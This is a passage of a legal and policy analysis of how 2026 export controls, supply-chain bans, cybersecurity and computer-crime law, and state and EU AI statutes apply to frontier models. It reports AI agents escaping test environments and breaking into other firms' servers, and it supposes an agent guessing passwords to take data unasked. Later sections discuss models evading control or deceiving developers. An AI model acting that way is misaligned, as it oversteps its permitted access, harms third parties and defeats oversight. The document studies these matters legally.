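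The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits the government well in one respect, because it expressly allows "interim controls" and gives the example of informing a person that an export now needs a licence. But the text in the U.S. Code applies those controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires an interagency process with a period for public comment. That process must take into account how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would stop it from spreading.

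In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process. Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not, at least for these models. The statute's wording does not allow an interim control before that process has finished. The government might reply that an interim control is only useful if it doesn't have to wait for a slow process, which makes practical sense but is not what the statute provides.

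### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter did not spell out its legal reasoning. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would need to establish four points:

1. The model is technology that the Commerce Department may control.
2. Using the model remotely releases that technology to the user.
3. The user is a foreign person.
4. A ban on all such use is proportionate to the risk.

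The first point is plausible for the model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added certain weights to the control list, which set a precedent for treating them as controlled technology. The Trump administration dropped that rule, but the military-intelligence regulation does not depend on the list. Lutnick's letter went further by naming the models themselves, which Mayer Brown calls a first.

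Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might avoid the controls through the exemption for software that its maker has widely disseminated. That exemption seems to fit open models better, since Anthropic sold the public access to Fable 5 but never released the weights.

Whether the second point holds depends on what the foreign person receives. A Canadian researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, might work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere. Showing them to the researcher is probably a deemed export, so Lutnick's letter had its strongest legal basis in this case. The letter was also most awkward here, because a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

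Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. She sends a prompt and gets back text, but she never sees the source code or the weights, which stay on the server. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange such material in speech or writing. Her summary reveals nothing about how the model works. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

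The bureau had taken the same view of cloud computing. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that a foreign customer who uses software on an American company's servers does not receive an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website after Lutnick's letter. An agency may change its position, but it would normally have to explain why.

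Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which they mostly can't. The deemed-export rule covers source code "but not object code", so an American company can give a finished program to a foreign employee in Chicago without making a deemed export. A person who merely queries Fable 5 receives much less than that. The lawyer in Toronto can't rely on this exclusion, because it applies only to releases inside the United States. The objection in her case is that the model has not crossed the border at all.

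The government's best reply is to point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If developers can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

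Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with much effort, yet the law does not treat object code as a deemed export. The analogy is imperfect because distillation may well be the more practical route for a rival laboratory. But distillation requires many queries, which could justify limiting query volume or checking suspicious accounts. It is a poor reason to cut off a lawyer asking about one contract.

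The third case is an output that helps someone build a cyberweapon. The regulations define technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item. If a foreign user got past the filters and obtained working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received them. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably reach such outputs. This is the government's most promising theory because it addresses the actual danger and doesn't rely on the false premise that a chat reveals the weights.

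The theory fits the letter badly, though. Lutnick restricted two whole models, not a class of outputs, and did not say which controlled items the outputs would help to make. Nearly all of Fable 5's output has nothing to do with weapons. To justify banning all access because some outputs are dangerous, the government would have to show that the filters were too weak to separate those outputs from harmless ones, a point on which it and Anthropic disagree.

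The third point is true of the people the letter names, because a "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. But the military-intelligence regulation covers spies in particular countries, and most foreign users of a chatbot have no connection with those spies.

When the Commerce Secretary sets the level of control under section 4817, he must consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The letter treats Canada like China, so it shows little sign that he did. The government could answer that a ban on selected countries could be evaded, because a Chinese officer can easily claim to be Canadian. But the same officer could also claim to be American. Only shutting out everyone would be sure to exclude him, and export law gives Commerce no direct power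 to stop Americans at home from using an American product. Lutnick got that result anyway, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

Other laws cover remote services more clearly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, already apply to certain cloud-based services. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers might qualify. Section 4817 bars controls under the relevant subsection on anything this exemption covers, although Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking such a limit. The bar does not apply to the military-intelligence regulation, so the government could still have argued for control under that regulation even if a court had found that the exemption covered a chatbot's answers.

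The letter was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees with access to the weights, but probably unlawful as applied to most ordinary users. Rozenshtein judged it more favorably, calling the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote three days after the letter, before its text was public.

### The lawsuit and the pending bill

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the letter, though Anthropic itself did not. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the letter aside, and said it would also seek an order blocking enforcement during the case. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

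Legion argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also invoked the exemption for informational materials. It was a sympathetic plaintiff, an American company with no evident link to any foreign military. But courts have limited power to review export decisions, so Legion might have lost even with a strong statutory argument.

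*Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have produced no ruling on whether access is an export. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, which gave the company the access it wanted and left the court little to set aside. Courts sometimes continue to hear such a case if the government stopped voluntarily and could start again. Legion could have cited Kessler's testimony as evidence of that risk. He told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypassed the June executive order, and that the industry now knew this.

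That remark is also the clearest evidence of a sanction behind the voluntary review. The order contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part, but the official in charge of export controls told Congress that his bureau could impose one. He said this after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, so it does not prove what OpenAI feared in June, but any developer planning a release after July would have had to take it seriously.

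Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick, in his letter, assumed it already had. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers believed current law did not give BIS this power. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. BIS's opinions on cloud computing are better evidence of what the existing law meant.

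The Act would settle whether BIS can control remote access to a model, but it would not by itself establish which models are too dangerous, what proof officials need or how a company gets a restriction lifted. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked about all of these, including the criteria for ending the restriction and who in the administration would decide.

### Why chips are easier to control

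Since October 2022, BIS has steadily tightened controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, mainly to slow China's development of frontier models. The legal basis for these controls is far less controversial than it is for Fable 5, because a chip is a physical object that crosses a border and BIS can describe it by its technical performance. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials can track goods by serial number. The argument holds for published weights but is too strong as a general claim. A model on a company's own servers also has a chokepoint, as Anthropic showed by switching off two of them in an evening.

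Chip smuggling is a familiar problem, but remote rental is harder for the law to address, because a Chinese laboratory can use chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule tried to manage the whole market with tiers of countries, a worldwide licensing system for chips and the new control on weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation".

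Its replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined power. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the threshold applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites.

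Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies.

The new rule controls remote access without treating the access itself as an export. It requires a licence for the chip, and renting it out counts only as a use of the chip. This makes the rule much closer to the traditional law than Lutnick's letter was. The rule also names the countries, sets a numerical threshold and applies to all companies equally. BIS put it into effect without a prior comment period but is accepting comments until January 2027. Parts of the rule are still open to dispute. Morrison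 Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of some earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and a data centre may need a new licence when it changes customers, even if no chip moves.

BIS could write a public rule for models too. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry on the control list, which would show all developers which technical abilities concern the government. In November the bureau instead formally removed the list entry for model weights, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry had not been enforced, so removing it changed little in practice, but it left private letters as the bureau's most obvious tool for restricting the next model. At the July hearing, a Republican congressman had asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national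 security".

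## Supply-chain bans, infrastructure rules and computer-crime law

An export-control letter goes directly to the developer, while other security laws affect the developer indirectly. Supply-chain rules act through its customers, infrastructure rules through the organisations its models might damage, and computer-crime law through its users. The government used supply-chain rules against Anthropic in February 2026, more than three months before the export letter. Its aim that time was to make the company loosen its limits on military use of Claude.

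### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of how the relationship broke down is the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Department of War had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

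In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, thought that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. In January he ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

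Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February, Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to provide it implies that the department can't do without Claude.

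Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### The two supply-chain statutes

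Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording. Each lets officials keep a supplier out of certain government purchases, including as a subcontractor.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
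| Purchases covered | Technology for the military's national security systems | Information technology bought by any executive agency |
| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. Before using it, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. The law does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' work. It also does not let him tell defence contractors whom to deal with in their private business, so Hegseth's boycott went far beyond it.

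### The August ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on all but one of its claims. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, for cases where the important facts are not in dispute.

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that it might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence, which nobody rebutted, that once the military has installed a Claude model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract.

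The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. Its lawyers told Lin at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This was the government's best argument, because nobody can fully inspect a frontier model. But that is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department also tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

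Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She thought that a wider reading would let the Secretary exclude any company he found too arrogant or difficult to trust. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures, and the department's regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, not from Michael. The timing also looked bad, because Michael's memo was ready one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here".

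Lin's constitutional findings matter more for other developers. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this, along with the two social media posts, as direct evidence that officials were violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. The government conceded that no statute supported the boycott. Lin also found that nine departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully by ordering an end to their own use of Anthropic's products.

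Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his own powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority over what agencies buy. The ruling also leaves the department free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government in the parallel case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

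### The appeal in Washington

The 2018 Act sends challenges directly to the appeals court in Washington and gives an excluded company 60 days to file a petition (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed on 9 March, and in April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

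On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

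The case depended largely on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent, and the majority decided that it does not. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains the reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. Under those definitions, a vendor that designs its product to refuse a use manipulates it to deny a function, whatever the vendor's motive.

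Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor willing and able to enforce its licence terms becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". For example, a firm might sell mapping software under a licence that forbids its use for targeting weapons, and build the next version to block that use. The firm could now count as a supply-chain risk even though it has told its customer what it is doing.

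The wording of the 2018 Act gives the majority some support. It refers to "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it applies "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. The department's fear also had some basis, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests, and a user cannot override those refusals as easily as a contract term. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

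Henderson's reading is still the better one. "Sabotage" already implies bad intent, but "introduce unwanted function" also describes what every programmer who creates a bug does, so Congress had a reason to add "maliciously" only to that phrase. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

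The two courts also disagreed about motive. The title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes the Washington court's view that the cause was the refused contract terms, not the company's speech. Michael's memo mentions both the refusal and the speech. Lin asked whether the government had proved that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet. That is hard to prove because the memo counts press coverage as part of the risk.

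Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. The government told the Washington court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but the September decision did not revive the boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed three major rulings favouring the executive since 2018.

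Of the five jobs in regulating frontier models, a supply-chain ban is best suited to correction, and only inside government, where an agency can remove a product from its own systems. The government can also set a standard for what it buys, as Hegseth did with his contract clause, and learn something about a model by testing it as a customer. It cannot use the ban to stop a release, and Anthropic needed no one's permission to announce Mythos Preview five weeks after the designation.

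The financial pressure can still be severe. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Such pressure can change how a developer behaves towards everyone, and officials used it against two safety limits. Review has worked better than it did for the June export letter, because the government had to file its reasons publicly and two courts examined them. But the answer took almost seven months and is not yet final.

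### Federal directives and the vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 contains orders to federal officials about defending computers. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days, until 2 July, to issue Binding Operational Directives through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

A Binding Operational Directive binds only civilian federal agencies. Military and intelligence systems have their own rules, which section 2 covers. A typical directive, from November 2021, required agencies to fix listed software flaws by set dates. A directive can still hurt a supplier. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It could presumably do the same with an AI model, and the effect would resemble a supply-chain ban covering civilian agencies.

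The order also calls on officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Here the government treats powerful models mainly as a means of defence, so it has a reason to widen access to the same models whose release it wants to slow.

The most novel part of section 2 is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview shows why officials might want one. If several companies' models each find thousands of flaws in the same widely used software, the people who maintain it may receive more reports than they can read, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks to deal with this:

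- coordinating scans, so that teams do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work
- finding flaws and checking that they are real
- deciding which repairs are most urgent and distributing the patches.

The Treasury leads the work, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies take part voluntarily. The order does not require a developer to hand over the flaws its models find, or a hospital to install a patch. The clearinghouse could still help officials track what models can do, since they could infer from a sudden rise in the number or difficulty of reported flaws that models had improved. They would usually learn this after a developer had built the model. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to any foreign intelligence service.

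### Incident reports and critical infrastructure

Operators of essential services have firmer duties. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, covered organisations must tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Act leaves the start date and many details to a final CISA rule. Some industries have stricter rules. Banks, for example, must notify their regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

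These reporting duties fall on the organisation that suffers the incident. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital reports it. The developer would have to report only if the incident also seriously affected its own systems. The hospital may not know which model was responsible, so CISA might receive a report about encrypted patient records that doesn't identify the model.

The government might be able to bring developers under these rules by designating them as critical infrastructure, because the statutory definition is broad. It covers physical or virtual systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2013 presidential directive divided critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and a 2024 memorandum kept the list. One sector is information technology, so a frontier laboratory arguably belongs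 to it already. The reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024 would cover almost any organisation in one of the sectors that is too large to count as a small business. The leading laboratories easily exceed that size.

A data centre fits the definition of critical infrastructure better than a laboratory does, because banks and hospitals that run their software in a large data centre may stop working the same day it fails. A few years ago, losing a chatbot would have been an inconvenience, but the case for including AI models in the definition gets stronger as more essential services depend on them.

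Designation as critical infrastructure brings fewer duties than the name implies. When the government designated election systems in January 2017, state officials gained priority for federal help but faced no new federal regulation. Binding security standards come from other laws for particular industries, such as the high-voltage electricity grid, and no regulator has comparable general authority over information technology companies. A 2013 executive order told officials to list the infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but expressly excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services. This exclusion suggests that regulating software companies by this route was politically difficult even then.

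Designation would probably mean incident reports, closer contact with CISA and, if Congress acted, security standards. Those could be valuable, especially for protecting model weights from theft. They would not help officials decide whether a model is fit for release, because infrastructure rules are designed to protect the operator from harm and keep its service running. This could even make a model harder to correct. If hospitals and utilities depend on it, a regulator charged with keeping them running has a strong reason to oppose switching it off.

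### What computer-crime law requires

Section 4 of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It names the identity fraud and wire fraud laws and, above all, 18 U.S.C. 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It does not create a new offence, since only Congress could do that. The order mentions AI agents only where someone is "employing" them to get data unlawfully.

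The Act protects practically every computer connected to the internet, and its offences differ in what the prosecutor has to prove. The broadest applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. Another covers knowingly sending code and thereby intentionally causing damage. Two lesser offences cover causing damage recklessly, or without any fault as to the damage, but both require that the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

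An early computer-crime case resembles the problem of AI agents. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that he meant to spread quietly from computer to computer. Because of a design mistake, it copied itself far too often and crashed machines across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage.

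A person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank is just as easy to convict. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes another to commit a criminal act as if they had done it themselves, and a prosecutor could in any case describe the agent as a tool, like Morris's program.

### An agent that breaks in without instructions

Suppose a laboratory tests an agent's hacking skills on what its engineers believe is a sealed copy of a company's network. A configuration error lets the agent reach the internet, break into a real firm's server and copy its customer records. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was similar.

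The agent cannot be guilty, because the Act punishes persons and the law does not treat software as a person. The engineers started the program that broke in, but they intended it to attack a simulated server that they were entitled to attack. Morris, by contrast, intended his program to enter other people's computers. Carelessness in setting up the test does not make the engineers guilty either, because the Act covers recklessness about damage but not about access.

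A prosecutor might instead charge the company, because federal courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. This doesn't help if no employee had the required intent. The prosecutor could then argue that the AI agent was acting for the company, like an employee, and that its evident aim of getting into the server should count as the company's intent. A court would have to extend the law considerably to agree, because an agent in the legal sense has traditionally been a person.

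The engineers' position gets worse if the laboratory learns of the first break-in, leaves the connection open and repeats the test. A jury might conclude that they intended the second break-in because they knew it was almost certain and went ahead anyway. That conclusion would still be difficult to reach, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Act's offence of obtaining information, partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files. A laboratory that deliberately used a faulty test as cover for an attack would be guilty, but one that was merely stubborn or negligent probably would not.

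Intent is harder to prove for ordinary users. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find a competitor's unpublished prices, and the agent guesses a password and takes them. If the manager expected it to search public websites, she did not intend the break-in. If she had watched it guess passwords the week before and gave it the same task again, a prosecutor could use the agent's logs to argue that she intended it. As agents need less detailed instructions, more of these cases will depend on what the user understood about how the agent usually behaves.

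Computer-crime law can punish some misuse after the event, and the threat of prison may deter other people. It provides no way to approve a model's release, and it applies to people's conduct regardless of what the model can do. Investigators can obtain a developer's records with a warrant or subpoena, but normally only once they suspect a crime. The law's greatest strength is that the government must prove its case in open court beyond reasonable doubt.

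The Act also lets some victims sue for their losses, but they too must prove a violation, including intent. It expressly bars suits under it for the negligent design of software. A firm harmed by a stray agent would usually have to rely on state negligence law, where it would have to prove only that the developer failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. But many states restrict claims for purely financial harm, which is often the main harm from a data breach.

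## How security law compares with statutes written for AI

Governments have mostly regulated AI through existing laws. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*, counts more than 1,825 entries on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity across 133 jurisdictions, against roughly 240 on copyright and fewer than 180 on competition. The first figure is weak evidence that security law is the main route, because it combines security with privacy and covers every kind of AI, including software that screens job applicants. The best-known actions in Sun's account came from privacy regulators. Italy's, for example, restricted ChatGPT in 2023, three years before the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. For frontier models, Sun finds that binding rules are arriving faster than enforcement, and in the United States and Europe most of those rules are in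 AI statutes.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

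A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which results would count as dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and when it brings in outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases a new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months. The law protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

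A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight of the model
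- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The second and third can happen without a human adversary, so SB 53 covers dangers that most security rules do not.

SB 53 is weaker once something has gone wrong. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but few events qualify. The theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic in scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so the company probably had no duty to report the break-in unless the models had also deceived it.

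California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. The law also requires companies to follow the frameworks they write, which could have more effect. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain level of hacking skill without certain safeguards, the company breaks the law by releasing one without them. But it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

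New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for these companies. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024, and both states ended up requiring transparency instead.

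Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits address a weakness of the California law, under which officials rely mostly on the developer to tell them whether it is following its own framework.

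### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

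- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from its development
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The last duty is in effect a security rule inside an AI statute. Sun recounts that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Commission relied on model providers' existing cybersecurity obligations and supported a staged release. But the Act covers far more than security. Its preamble refers to risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for companies to assess four risks in every case: mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking, harmful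 manipulation and loss of control.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

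The Commission has the formal power to do what Lutnick did to Fable 5, at least within the EU, but it would probably take longer. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", during which the provider can offer commitments. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

By early December the Commission had not publicly ordered any model off the market. Its first enforcement cases may concern AI agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such incidents. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal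 investigations of both companies as early as that month.

### The dispute over incidents during testing

The Next Web noted that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. If that exclusion covers a test, the company has no duty under the Act to report what happened in it.

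Much depends on timing. Suppose a company tests an unreleased model in March, the model escapes and copies another firm's customer records, and the company puts it on sale in Europe in May. The March test appears to fall within the exclusion. If the same thing happened in June, it would not, because the model would already be on the market. Companies keep testing models after release, so the exclusion cannot cover every escape. (A model available only to a few American partners may not be on the EU market at all, so a US request to limit early access could also postpone European duties.)

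The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data. The Commission might argue that this exception applies once the agent reaches a real server. That argument is weak, because engineers who thought their simulation was sealed off were not running such a trial.

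Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which would be hard to do if the Act did not apply before release. The companies could answer that providers only have to address those risks once the model is on the market. Overall, the companies have the stronger case unless the model was already on the EU market.

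Even if the Act applies, the company has to report only a "serious incident", which the Act defines as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying customer records might qualify, because data-protection law protects a fundamental right, but an agent entering a server and taking nothing might not.

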